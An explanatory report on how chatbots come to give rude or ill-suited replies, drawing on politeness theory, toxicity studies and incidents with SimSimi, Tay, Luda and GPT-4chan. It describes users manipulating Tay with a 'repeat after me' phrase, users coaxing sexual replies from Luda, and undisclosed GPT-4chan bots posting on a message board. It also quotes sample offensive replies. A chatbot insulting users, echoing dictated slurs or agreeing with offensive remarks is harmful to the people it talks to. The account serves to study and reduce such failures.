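# Rude and ill-suited chatbot replies: how they arise, how they are filtered, and how users judge them

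## What counts as a rude or ill-suited reply, and how a chatbot produces one

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. Many chatbots do a single job, such as answering a bank's customers. An open-domain chatbot will talk about anything, and people use it for company and amusement as well as for help. Chatbots range from ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum presented in 1966, to today's assistants, which are built on language models. These models write text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word-piece, given the text so far. Many people enjoy chatbots, but both old and new ones have at times insulted their users, sworn at them, pried or missed the point. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao is a recent example.

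A user mentions a recent trip abroad, and the chatbot replies that the people of that country are foolish and asks the user to agree. Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) use this exchange, translated from Japanese and with the country's name removed, to illustrate a fault they call "lack of sociality" in *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*. The reply leaves the user to choose between agreeing with a slur and starting a quarrel, and it ignores the trip, which the user wanted to talk about. A chatbot could easily ignore the user's topic without showing contempt. In another of their examples, the user has just said that something to do with the clarinet was hard but enjoyable, and the chatbot asks what bread the user likes. That question wouldn't offend anyone, but it is ill-suited because it has nothing to do with what the user said.

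A rude reply is one that a reasonable user would take as disrespect, such as an insult, contempt, a threat or unwelcome swearing. An ill-suited reply is one that does not fit the situation, for example because it is off topic, repetitive, too intimate or in the wrong tone. The remark about foolish foreigners is both rude and ill-suited, while the question about bread is only ill-suited. Most rude replies are also ill-suited, since disrespect seldom fits the situation, but many ill-suited replies are civil.

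Rudeness is defined here by how a user would take the reply, because a chatbot's words can hurt even when it intends nothing by them. A list of forbidden words would miss contextual offence, where a reply that looks harmless on its own offends because of what it answers. For example, if a user writes "I'm worthless" and the chatbot replies "That's true", the reply is offensive even though it contains no offensive word.

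Higashinaka and colleagues also counted faults in five Japanese chatbots. Lack of sociality made up 0 to 2.4% of the faults. In the three older systems, ignored questions and remarks with no clear point together made up 35 to 66%. These are percentages of faulty replies, not of all replies, and the two newer systems contributed only ten conversations each. The count also gives an insult the same weight as a repeated sentence, although users don't experience them as equal.

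### Face and relevance

Linguists do not agree on a definition of politeness. Dimitrova-Galaczi, in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*, attributes this to a tension between what is universal in politeness and what is specific to each language, and recommends separating the everyday notion from the theoretical one. The definition of a rude reply above uses the everyday notion, though politeness theory helps explain why such replies hurt.

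Brown and Levinson developed the most influential theory of politeness to explain why speakers of unrelated languages build polite sentences in such similar ways (*Politeness*, 1987). It rests on "face", which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as the public self-image that everyone in a conversation tries to maintain. Positive face is the wish to be liked and respected. Brown and Levinson define it as the want that one's wants "be desirable to at least some others" (quoted in eLanguages, *social interaction and face*). Negative face is the wish to act without interference or imposition. "What a stupid question!", an example from Lancaster University's *Politeness and impoliteness*, attacks positive face.

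The linguist Jonathan Culpeper reversed this theory to classify ways of being impolite, which he sets out in Lancaster University's *Strategies*. Name-calling, swearing and snubbing damage positive face. Threats, ridicule and questions too intimate for the relationship damage negative face. He also includes failing to be polite when people expect it, such as not thanking someone for a present.

In a conversation between a person and a chatbot, only the person has face to lose. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) makes this point when asking why people say "please" to a chatbot, but it matters more for how the chatbot treats the user. People have a reason to be polite to each other because a speaker who protects the listener's face can expect the same in return, and one who attacks it risks retaliation. A chatbot has no such reason, so any manners it has must come from its data, training,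 instructions and filters. The user still feels slighted by a rude reply. Van Duijn and colleagues describe research going back to 1994 which holds that people apply social rules to computers even when they know no person is there.

Face accounts for rudeness but not for the question about bread, where the older idea of relevance is more useful. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people who talk together normally assume a shared purpose and expect each contribution to serve it. He divided this cooperative principle into maxims about the amount, truth, relevance and clarity of what people say. The maxim for relevance is "Be relevant." In Grice's example, someone mixing the ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth might be welcome later. He put "Be polite" in a separate group of social and moral maxims,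 much as this account separates rude replies from ill-suited ones.

Relevance is a loose standard for small talk. Grice noted that casual conversation gives participants a good deal of latitude, and he found it hard to say how they may legitimately change the subject. His maxims are also hard to apply to chatbot replies. When Higashinaka and colleagues asked two experts to label chatbot faults with categories drawn mainly from the maxims, the experts' agreement was only 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.57 with the revised list, in which labellers first check whether a reply breaks the basic form of conversation, for example by leaving a question unanswered or ignoring a greeting. People can tell fairly reliably that a reply has ignored a question, but they are much worse at saying which maxim it breaks.

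### Four hard cases

Culpeper warns against treating any wording as rude in itself, since name-calling can be banter that strengthens a friendship. A chatbot that writes "you muppet" to a user who has been happily trading mock abuse with it is neither being rude nor misreading the situation, but the same words would be rude to a newcomer who wants help with a form. Some settings also allow rudeness from the start. Lancaster University's *Concepts* gives the House of Commons as an example, and an app that advertises itself as an insult game would be another. The "reasonable user" in the definition therefore has to be a user in that particular conversation who knows what came before.

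**A cold refusal.** Every refusal threatens face a little. But Grice allowed for speakers who openly opt out of cooperating ("my lips are sealed"), and a chatbot that writes only that it cannot help does the same. This bare refusal is neither rude nor ill-suited if the user asked for a stranger's home address. Its tone is ill-suited if the user has just written about a death in the family and wants help with a eulogy. *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025) includes in its list of chatbot errors a category for replies that lack the emotion people associate with the situation. A refusal becomes rude when its wording criticizes the user as a person, for instance by treating an innocent question as a sign of bad character. Reasonable users will disagree about when coldness becomes contempt, and no definition will settle every case.

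A reply can be polite and still be ill-suited. When a user asked one of the Japanese chatbots which prefecture the city of Yokosuka is in, it answered that it was moving to Yokosuka from Yokohama. This reply is ill-suited but not rude. From a person it might seem like a snub, but a chatbot more likely failed to use the question. Politeness itself can also be ill-suited. In Persian *taarof*, a ritual of offers and refusals, the right answer is often the opposite of the direct one. Van Duijn and colleagues report a test in which a standard measure rated 84.5% of a model's responses polite, but only 41.7% were right for the culture.

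"I hope you don't mind my asking, but are you happy in your marriage?" is gently worded but still intrudes on the user's negative face, the wish not to be imposed on. The question is ill-suited to a shopping assistant, but it may fit very well on a companion app where the user has brought up the marriage. If the user declines to answer and the chatbot keeps pressing, the reply also becomes rude, because a reasonable user would start to see disrespect.

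### Three ways of getting a reply

The simplest chatbots look up their replies in a store of messages, each paired with one or more replies. The program finds the stored message closest to the user's and sends a reply paired with it. In a teachable chatbot such as SimSimi, users supply the pairs, and the program sends one person's replies to others. A lookup chatbot can send an insult only if someone has entered it, but a poor match can make even a harmless reply ill-suited. For example, a program that compares words may match "I've lost my dad" with "I've lost my keys" and suggest looking under the sofa.

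A language model has no finished replies to look up. It takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word-piece that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

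Here w₁ to wₙ are the word-pieces of the reply, and the context is everything that came before it. Each piece changes the odds for the next, so a hostile word makes the words that usually follow it more likely. The program normally picks each piece with some randomness, which developers adjust through a setting called temperature, so the same message can get a polite reply one day and a rude one the next. Even if a model had only a one in 100,000 chance of producing an insult in each reply, a service sending ten million replies a day would send about a hundred insults daily.

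The third method adds training on human ratings. People see two or more replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. What the chatbot learns depends on what raters like, and raters may not be able to explain their preferences. When Monteiro, Pereira and Salgado (2026), in *Conversational-Linguistic Politeness for Chatbot Design*, showed six people sample chatbot dialogues, the participants associated them with values such as kind, cold and rude. In a later workshop with seven people, participants struggled to explain why some phrases worked better than others. Both groups were tiny, but raters only have to choose a reply, not explain their choice. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025),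 human evaluators preferred the models' polite replies, although the models used politeness strategies in systematically different ways from people.

A language model's context includes more than the user's latest message. It usually starts with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see, followed by the earlier messages. The model does not by itself remember the last exchange, so the surrounding software assembles this text again for every reply. An instruction to play a sarcastic friend makes jibes more probable. So does a run of swearing, whichever side began it, and the chatbot's own last insult is part of the text that its next reply continues. The earlier messages also make banter recognisable. A simple lookup program that matches only the latest message cannot tell a friend from a newcomer. Even a language model usually has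 no tone of voice or facial expression to go on.

### Where rudeness can enter, and where developers can stop it

The stages of building a chatbot come in a fairly standard order. Van Duijn and colleagues have their students build a small one by splitting text into word-pieces, pretraining a model, fine-tuning it and putting it to use. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict collected text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings. Developers pretrained one of the newer Japanese chatbots on 2.1 billion pairs of Twitter messages, then fine-tuned it on their own chat data. Commercial services commonly add a safety classifier, a model that scores a message or reply for offensiveness so that the service can block or replace it.

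| Stage | How rudeness can enter | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Insults and quarrels arrive with the rest of the text | Developers remove abusive text or reject users' entries |
| Pretraining | The model learns which remarks tend to draw insults | Little, beyond the choice of data |
| Fine-tuning | Raters reward a cutting joke, or the examples omit a situation | Courteous examples and low ratings for contempt |
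| Instructions | The system prompt asks for a harsh or mocking character | The system prompt sets limits on tone |
| Conversation | The user swears, provokes or asks for abuse | The user changes the subject or starts afresh |
| Filter | The classifier passes an insult that contains no offensive word | The classifier catches the reply before the user sees it |

A teachable chatbot skips most of these stages. A user's entry can go straight from the data to another user's screen, with only a filter in between. Language models pass through every stage, which gives developers more chances to intervene but makes it harder to find where a given insult came from. Developers have the least control over the conversation stage. *The human side of human-chatbot interaction* (Rapp, Curti and Boldi, 2021), a review of 83 studies, cites a comparison of 100 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and 100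 instant-messaging conversations between people, which found that people swore more at the chatbot.

### Enjoyment, satisfaction and trust

Researchers need to measure entertainment value, satisfaction and trust separately, because a user can find a rude reply funny and still think the chatbot is poor, or like the chatbot but not tell it anything important. Entertainment value is how much fun the user has in the conversation, regardless of how useful it is. Satisfaction is the user's overall judgement of the experience. Trust is the user's willingness to rely on what the chatbot says or to confide in it.

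Satisfaction depends heavily on what people expected. In the studies that Rapp and colleagues reviewed, customers who expected a simple service chatbot to handle simple requests were satisfied, while first-time users who hoped for something like human conversation were disappointed and frustrated. By the same logic, someone who opens an app for cheeky answers may be satisfied by a reply that would make another person stop using it.

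Fun can also make a chatbot less useful. In a test with 76 people, many preferred to study with QuizBot, a chatbot that teaches facts, because it was fun, but they spent 11.7% of their time with it on things other than learning. Its developers thought that students might have lost interest without the chat. People may also trust a less charming chatbot more. In a study of 1,280 people taking part in job interviews with a chatbot, interviewees were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive interviewer than in a warm, cheerful one when the stakes were high. All these studies date from 2020 or earlier, before the current assistants, and neither QuizBot nor the interviewer was rude, so they show only that the measures can diverge. A star rating in an app store combines fun, usefulness and trust into one number, which is a good reason to code the complaints in the reviews as well.

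## Chatbots that learn their replies from users

Rude replies are easiest to trace in a teachable chatbot, because a person typed every one of them. The best-known example is SimSimi, a round yellow character that the South Korean company ISMaker released in 2002 for small talk. On the App Store's *SimSimi* page, the developer credits tens of millions of people with teaching the program its replies by hand. Because strangers wrote its replies, SimSimi can be both funny and vicious.

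### From one user's entry to another user's screen

SimSimi looks up its replies in a database of message-and-reply pairs written by its users. A user opens the "teach" function and enters a message and a reply to it, such as "hello" and "hi, how was school?" When someone else later writes "hello there", SimSimi may send that reply. *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform* (Song, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database holds 141.6 million pairs.

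When SimSimi has no suitable reply stored, it asks the user what it should have answered and adds the suggestion to its main database, according to Chin, Baek and colleagues (2025) in *Chatbots’ Empathetic Conversations and Responses*.

Song and colleagues mention that SimSimi's matching uses the similarity of the texts and their context, but they give no formula. Chkroun and Azaria (2021), in *A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants*, give more detail for Safebot, a teachable chatbot they built for research. Safebot turns each sentence into a list of 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then measures how far apart two lists a and b are:

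distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A distance of 0 between two sentences means a perfect match. "Do you have hobbies?" is 0.1725 away from "Are there any hobbies that you enjoy?" and 0.668 away from "Any plans for tonight?" Chkroun and Azaria set the limit at 0.3, beyond which Safebot asks the user to teach it a reply. A looser limit would produce more ill-suited replies, but a stricter one would make Safebot ask for teaching more often, giving pranksters more chances to teach it bad replies.

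Accounts differ on how SimSimi chooses among the replies stored for a message. The Next Web's *This obscure Korean bot has quietly turned into a swearing machine* (2016) described SimSimi as sending a random reply from its database, while Song and colleagues write that it selects the most appropriate one. The program may have changed between the two accounts, or the reporter may have simplified. Random choice is easy to calculate with, and it is a fair approximation for a greeting, which gives the program little context for ranking the replies.

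### The arithmetic of stored replies

Suppose that users have stored 200 replies to "hello" and that 30 of them are rude. If the program picks at random, one greeting draws a rude reply 30 times in 200, or 15% of the time. The chance that ten separate picks are all polite is 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 20%. Someone who says hello ten times therefore has about an 80% chance of at least one rude reply. In general, with r rude replies among n and k picks:

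P(at least one rude reply) = 1 − (1 − r/n)ᵏ

One person could type those 30 entries in an afternoon. Replies are even easier to spoil when few people have taught the chatbot how to answer a message. If nobody has entered a reply to a particular schoolgirl's name, a single insult makes 100% of the replies to that name rude.

Song and colleagues examined 40,152 English message-reply pairs that users had taught SimSimi. Ten other users labelled each pair, and 25.38% of the pairs counted as offensive. This is not the rate at which SimSimi sends rude replies. The labels covered sexual language as well as insults and applied to the whole pair, so the offensive part may be the message rather than the reply. SimSimi also sends some pairs more often than others.

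Users also teach chatbots kind replies. Chin, Baek and colleagues studied the replies SimSimi sent between 2016 and 2021 to people who wrote about feeling depressed. They judged 77.7% of 3,108 replies to be therapeutic, meaning they showed empathy or attentive listening, or asked an open question. A chatbot that learns this way repeats whatever people entered for a given message, and the people who enter replies to "I'm sad" seem to differ from those who enter replies to "hello" or a classmate's name.

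### Why a few users can shape what everyone hears

Teaching a chatbot a rude reply is fun, partly because the user can imagine a stranger's reaction. Adding a polite one is less rewarding, especially for a greeting that already has a hundred polite answers. Once the program answers sensibly, well-meaning users have little reason to keep teaching it, but pranksters still do. Common greetings also attract many pranksters, because an insult stored under "hello" will reach far more people than one stored under an obscure question.

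Users who teach a chatbot an insult have usually faced no consequences. "There's no repercussions for you," Liam Hackett of the anti-bullying campaign Ditch the Label said of SimSimi in the BBC's *Anti-bullying campaigners call for a ban on chatbot app SimSimi*. The victim sees only the chatbot, so they cannot tell who wrote the insult. Chkroun and Azaria argue that a small minority of malicious users can in this way undo much of the work of developers and other users.

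To deter users from teaching it offensive replies, Safebot records who taught each reply and deletes everything that a repeat offender has taught. The 192 people in the Safebot experiment were explicitly invited to play a nasty user, so it cannot show how many ordinary users would do the same. SimSimi's developer now also promises to act against accounts whose entries other users report.

Replies that users teach SimSimi can also appear in other apps, because its developer sells access to them. In November 2012, Apple removed Boyfriend Maker, a dating game rated for ages 4 and over, from the App Store because of violent sexual chat. The game used SimSimi's chat engine, so SimSimi's users may have written some of those lines.

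### Thailand, Ireland and Brazil

SimSimi became a craze in Thailand in early 2012. It often made offensive remarks when users typed certain names, particularly those of politicians, according to The Nation's *Libel warning over sharp-tongued chat robot*. The communications minister warned that people who posted libellous replies online could be prosecuted even if the program had produced them. The president of an association of Thai language teachers feared that users would come to think rude words were normal. Fierce Network's *Thai chatbot opens defamation debate* reports that parents complained to the culture ministry about what the program was telling their children. The culture minister told the Bangkok Post that she saw the app's popularity with young people as a sign of weakening family ties, in remarks reproduced in *Foul-mouthed chat app has Thai Cultural Heralds up in arms* (2012).

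Reports from the time describe pressure on SimSimi's developer, although later accounts, including the BBC's, often say that Thailand banned the chatbot. On 3 February the American broadcaster PRI (2012) reported that the developer had agreed to accept a list of Thai curse words and erase them. A Fierce Network column then reported that the developer had withdrawn Thai altogether, so that SimSimi answered every Thai sentence with "I have no response". The column called this an effective ban but described no formal order. It also reported that English questions about the prime minister still drew insults.

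Five years later, the targets were schoolchildren in Ireland. Pupils entered insults under each other's names, and anyone who typed a name could read them. In the BBC's *SimSimi*, a 15-year-old in Dublin said that a friend's name at first produced only inside jokes, but within a couple of days something mean came up every time the friend looked. A teacher described insults about weight, looks, and very personal things that only classmates might know. These replies hurt more than random insults because the people who wrote them knew the victim.

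The developer had anticipated the problem. The City's *The digital playground bully* (2017) quotes its text in the Windows app store, which warned of "abusers" and described SimSimi's words as "totally taught by users and not intended by the developer". Users did write the insults, but the developer had built the system that delivered them. The developer suspended the app in Ireland on 29 March 2017. TheJournal.ie's *Controversial 'bullying' app SimSimi goes offline in Ireland* reported that the program then answered every message with "I do not talk in Ireland for a while". In Britain, where campaigners were calling for a ban, SimSimi ranked sixth among free apps in Apple's store.

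SimSimi also went offline in Brazil in April 2018, after accusations that it had sent sexual messages, bullying and death threats. This caused particular alarm because so many children used it. The developer called the suspension inevitable and acknowledged "a significant negative social impact". A threat from SimSimi is normally just a stored sentence, though a frightened child would be unlikely to know that. In its App Store text, the developer explains that somebody taught the program lines such as "I'm watching you" to embarrass people, and that the app cannot use the camera.

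The app has since returned to Brazil with an age rating of 18, and users there rate it 3.4 out of 5. Its present size is hard to establish. Chin, Baek and colleagues report more than 400 million users and up to 200 million messages a day. *User-Chatbot Conversations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Chin, Lima and colleagues, had already given the same two numbers in 2023, but there the 400 million referred to conversations, not users.

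### Tay

Microsoft's researchers used SimSimi in 2014 as a benchmark for the first version of XiaoIce, their chatbot for Chinese users, and SimSimi influenced XiaoIce's design, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018). XiaoIce had held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident, by the time Microsoft tried something similar in English.

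Microsoft released Tay, which wrote in the style of a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was meant to learn from its ordinary exchanges with people there, whereas SimSimi's users have to fill in a form to teach it a reply. Some Twitter users began sending Tay racist and sexist messages, and within hours it was posting such messages itself.

Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts, so these involved no learning. They had found that Tay would repeat a sentence if they wrote "repeat after me". It is still not publicly known whether Microsoft built this function in or Tay learned it. Repeating an insult to the person who dictated it does little harm in a private chat, but Tay posted in public under Microsoft's name, where other people could take the words for Tay's own.

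Tay also wrote offensive posts that users had not dictated. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* likewise describes how Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive posts of its own. Such replies are more worrying than dictated ones because a user could get one by asking an ordinary question. However, a single answer is not enough to tell whether Tay took the idea from that day's tweets or from the material Microsoft started with.

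Microsoft took Tay offline within 16 hours of its release, after more than 96,000 tweets. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The attack was real, but by citing a vulnerability Microsoft also conceded a fault in the design. It had given Tay safe, prepared answers about certain contentious subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police, but had not stopped strangers from dictating what Tay said. A week later Microsoft put Tay back online by accident during testing, and it posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police before the company removed it again. Microsoft released Tay's successor, Zo, that December.

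### Luda and private messages

The Korean chatbot Luda (Iruda in full) learned prejudice without anyone having to attack it. Its developer, Scatter Lab, launched it in December 2020 with the character of a 20-year-old female student. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, its initial training data was 10 billion messages that real couples had exchanged on KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app. When a user mentioned lesbians, Luda replied that it hated them and that they looked disgusting.

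Luda learned from KakaoTalk messages that couples had written to each other, whereas SimSimi's teachers know that strangers will read their entries and Tay's users knew that they were talking to a machine in public. People say things to a partner that they would not say to a stranger, including endearments, private jokes and contempt for other people. A chatbot that learns from such messages can sound warm and natural, which is presumably why Scatter Lab wanted them. But the same warmth is too intimate for many conversations with strangers, and the chatbot learns the contempt too. Some users also deliberately tried to get sexual replies from Luda and shared their methods online.

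Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021, about three weeks after launching it, amid anger over its replies and its use of private messages. South Korea's privacy regulator fined the company that April. Removing every insult from the data would not have resolved the privacy complaint, because the couples had never meant their messages for a chatbot.

### Learning from everyone and remembering one person

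SimSimi still learns from its users in 2026. Its developer distinguishes "Everyone's SimSimi", which anyone can teach and which works as it did in 2002, from a "Personal SimSimi", which belongs to one owner. The owner can also type its replies by hand, so a rude message from a Personal SimSimi may come directly from a person.

Chin, Lima and colleagues describe newer chatbots that remember a user's past conversations in order to personalise later ones. The software typically saves notes about that user and adds them to the text from which the language model writes its next reply. If a user asks such a chatbot to call them "you old goat", it may do so again the next week, but it will not call other users that. Everyone's SimSimi, by contrast, could repeat the phrase to a stranger within minutes.

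Some developers also train later language models on users' conversations. One person's words can then reach others, but only after the company has selected the data, trained a new model and released it, so a prank has no immediate effect. Users cannot easily tell which process shaped a reply. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of reviews of a companion chatbot, cites a reviewer who thought that other people's bad behaviour had corrupted the chatbot. The reviewer may have been right, but a language model can also produce such language without learning it from users, because its pretraining text already contains a lot of it.

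## How language models learn rudeness from collected text

A language model can insult a user even if no one deliberately taught it to. Much of its pretraining text comes from the web, where people often insult each other. By learning to predict that text, the model also becomes able to write insults and continue quarrels.

### What pretraining rewards

For each word in the collected text, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to it, given the words before. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make this sum as large as possible:

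L = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words of the collected text in order. *DialoGPT* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to conversation by joining the messages of each Reddit exchange into one text and training a model to predict each reply from the messages before it.

Training scores a language model on the probability it gives each word in the text, regardless of whether the word is kind. If a writer used the word "idiot", raising its probability there from 10% to 20% improves the score exactly as much as the same increase for "thanks" in a friendlier text.

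Suppose the collected text contains 100 replies to insults, of which 40 are insults themselves, and 1,000 replies to friendly remarks, of which 20 are insults. If the model gives a probability q to an insulting reply after an insult, those 100 replies add this much to the sum:

40 log q + 60 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to −157.7 if q is 2%, −67.3 if q is 40% and −142.4 if q is 90%. The best value is 40%, the true share, so the training program penalises a model that is too polite as well as one that is too hostile. For replies to friendly remarks, the best value is 2%. A user who insults this model is therefore 20 times as likely to get an insult back as a friendly user, although nobody wrote a rule about retaliation. The model learns to give kind replies to kind remarks in the same way.

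### Rude continuations of harmless openings

Models also produce hostile text without provocation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens, using 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers cut each sentence in half, and five language models continued each first half 25 times. Perspective, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion, which is close to this report's definition of a rude reply.

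Depending on the model, harmless openings had a 44 to 60% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, and toxic openings had an 82 to 90% chance. The risk in a single try is much lower. If every harmless opening carried the same risk, a 50% chance over 25 tries would mean about 2.7% per try. A later replication, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), found that 4.2% of continuations from GPT-2, one of the five models, crossed the same toxicity threshold.

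Some harmless openings led every model to write a highly toxic continuation. Several of these openings ended with an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". On the web, an opening quotation mark often comes before angry speech, which may be why the models continued in that tone.

Gehman and colleagues also found that about 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities when collecting it. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic text, the share of harmless openings that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. When they used toxic text instead, it rose to 77%. Since both versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that the training text caused the difference. The opening also affects toxicity. A model set to write in the style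 of Wikipedia was much less toxic than the others when it wrote without an opening, but almost as toxic when it had to continue someone else's sentence.

When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand, they agreed with the scorer 80% of the time. The scorer relies heavily on swearwords, and such scorers tend to score harmless sentences too high when they mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man". A scorer that sees only the reply will also miss replies that are offensive only in context.

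### Agreeing with offensive comments

Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Just Say No*, measured how offensive comments are in context by asking people to read whole conversations. They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from May to October 2019, half of them from communities known for toxic talk. They chose 1,000 of these threads at random and the other 1,000 because a classifier rated the last comment as offensive.

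Two models then added a reply to every thread. One was DialoGPT, which Microsoft had trained on 147 million Reddit exchanges after removing replies that contained listed offensive phrases. Microsoft still withheld the program for generating replies because of "occasional toxic outputs". The other was GPT-3, a much larger general model from OpenAI. The researchers gave GPT-3 each thread with an introduction saying it was a conversation between people on Reddit.

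Five crowd workers read each thread. They marked which comments were offensive, and whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the earlier ones. A label counted if at least two of the five chose it. The workers often differed. Their agreement was 0.42 on offensiveness and 0.22 on stance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the combined labels closely matched those of a careful annotator who checked 40 threads.

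GPT-3 gave an offensive reply in 389 of the 2,000 threads (19.5%) and DialoGPT in 179 (9.0%). The Reddit users were more offensive than either model. DialoGPT had learned from filtered text and GPT-3 had instructions to continue a Reddit thread, so the gap between them does not show that larger models are ruder. In a later test, GPT-3's replies were also more than twice as long as DialoGPT's, which made them more likely to include something offensive. Both rates would probably be lower in ordinary chat, since the researchers had sought out hostile threads.

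Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained a listed bad word or phrase, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of the Reddit users'. Removing offensive phrases from DialoGPT's training text seems to have reduced swearing but left a good deal of contempt.

Most of the offensive replies were offensive in themselves, but some were offensive only because they agreed with an earlier offensive comment. In an example from the workers' labelling screen, a Reddit user calls Alabama "a garbage state" and a chatbot answers, "No surprises there." Of the Reddit users' replies to offensive comments, 41.62% agreed with the comment, compared with 12.89% of their replies to safe comments. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

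Baheti and colleagues suggest that chatbots learn to agree with offensive comments because readers who agree are more likely to reply. Suppose 100 people read an offensive comment. Ten agree with it, and five of them reply. Of the 90 who don't agree, only seven reply, because most would rather stay out of it. Five of the 12 replies, or 42%, then agree with the comment, although only 10% of the readers do. The training data includes these replies but nothing from the 88 people who stayed silent, so the model learns that agreement is a normal response to offensive comments.

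This explanation is plausible but untested, since Reddit threads do not show who read a comment without replying. Some of the agreement may come from communities where most members share the offensive view. The pattern also held beyond the 2,000 threads. When the researchers ran their own classifiers over 5 million threads, they found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones.

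The researchers then tried to train the habit out of DialoGPT. In one method, they trained it further on replies that their classifiers had marked as safe and neutral. In the other, they put labels such as "safe" before the training replies and supplied the same labels when the model replied. Two annotators judged the results on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies agreeing with the last comment |
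|---|---|---|
| Original DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Further training on safe, neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Labels in front of replies | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Blender | 13.6% | 26.0% |

Further training reduced the offensive replies from 65 to 46 and the agreeing replies from 53 to 43. The second drop is small enough to be chance. Blender, a Facebook chatbot fine-tuned on polite conversations, was the least offensive of the four but agreed the most, often with openings such as "I know right?" Polite training examples can therefore leave contextual offence in place, and may even encourage it, because agreeing is usually polite.

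### GPT-4chan

In June 2022, the YouTuber and AI researcher Yannic Kilcher released GPT-4chan, a language model fine-tuned on posts from a single message board. According to The Next Web, he started with an existing model, GPT-J, and trained it on more than 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board known for hate speech and conspiracy theories. Kilcher said the model captured the board's mix of "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust" (quoted in The Gradient, 2022).

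Kilcher also let bots running the model post on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period, about a tenth of the board's usual daily traffic. Users became suspicious because the bots posted so much. The bots' abuse did not stand out because abuse was normal on /pol/.

Kilcher called the project a prank that did little harm, given what people on /pol/ expect. Many AI researchers disagreed, partly because he had published the model for anyone to use. People downloaded it more than 1,400 times before the model-sharing site Hugging Face blocked access. The site's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" (Fortune, 2022).

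Kilcher also said that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test. The Gradient's article points out that all the models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version of the test, so a small gain could just mean that GPT-4chan's answers were more random. A later model trained on 4chan text lost 7.79 points on the same test, according to its Hugging Face page.

### Bland, repetitive and misplaced replies

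The pretraining objective also produces civil but ill-suited replies. Early neural chatbots were notorious for saying "I don't know", which is a plausible answer to almost any question, as *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) points out. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on 20 million pairs of lines from film and television subtitles. When they asked the model how old it was, it ranked "I don't know" well above "Twenty-five".

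This can happen even when most people give a proper answer. Suppose 100 people answer a question about their age. Six say "I don't know", and no answer from the other 94 occurs more than four times. "I don't know" is then the most likely reply, and a program that always picks the most likely reply will give it every time. Picking with some randomness avoids this.

Li, Galley and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising replies that are common whatever the message:

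score = log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

A larger λ means a heavier penalty. In tests on Twitter conversations, a variant of this method raised the number of different word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. The DialoGPT team tried to go further by training their model to give replies that made the user's message easy to guess. The model often repeated the message, which earned a perfect score but made the conversation tedious.

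Subtitles also don't show who is speaking, so the researchers had to treat each line as a reply to the one before, although both might belong to the same character or the second might start a new scene. When they asked the model "What are you doing?", its more likely answers included "Get out of here", which would suit a tense film scene but is rude to a user making small talk. Its candidate answers to other questions included the names Robert and John and the ages five, eight and twenty-five, because it had learned from thousands of characters but had not learned a single consistent identity. GPT-4chan had the same weakness. Kilcher said that users on /pol/ noticed its "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". Collected text often leaves out the relationship between speakers too, which makes banter hard to tell from abuse.

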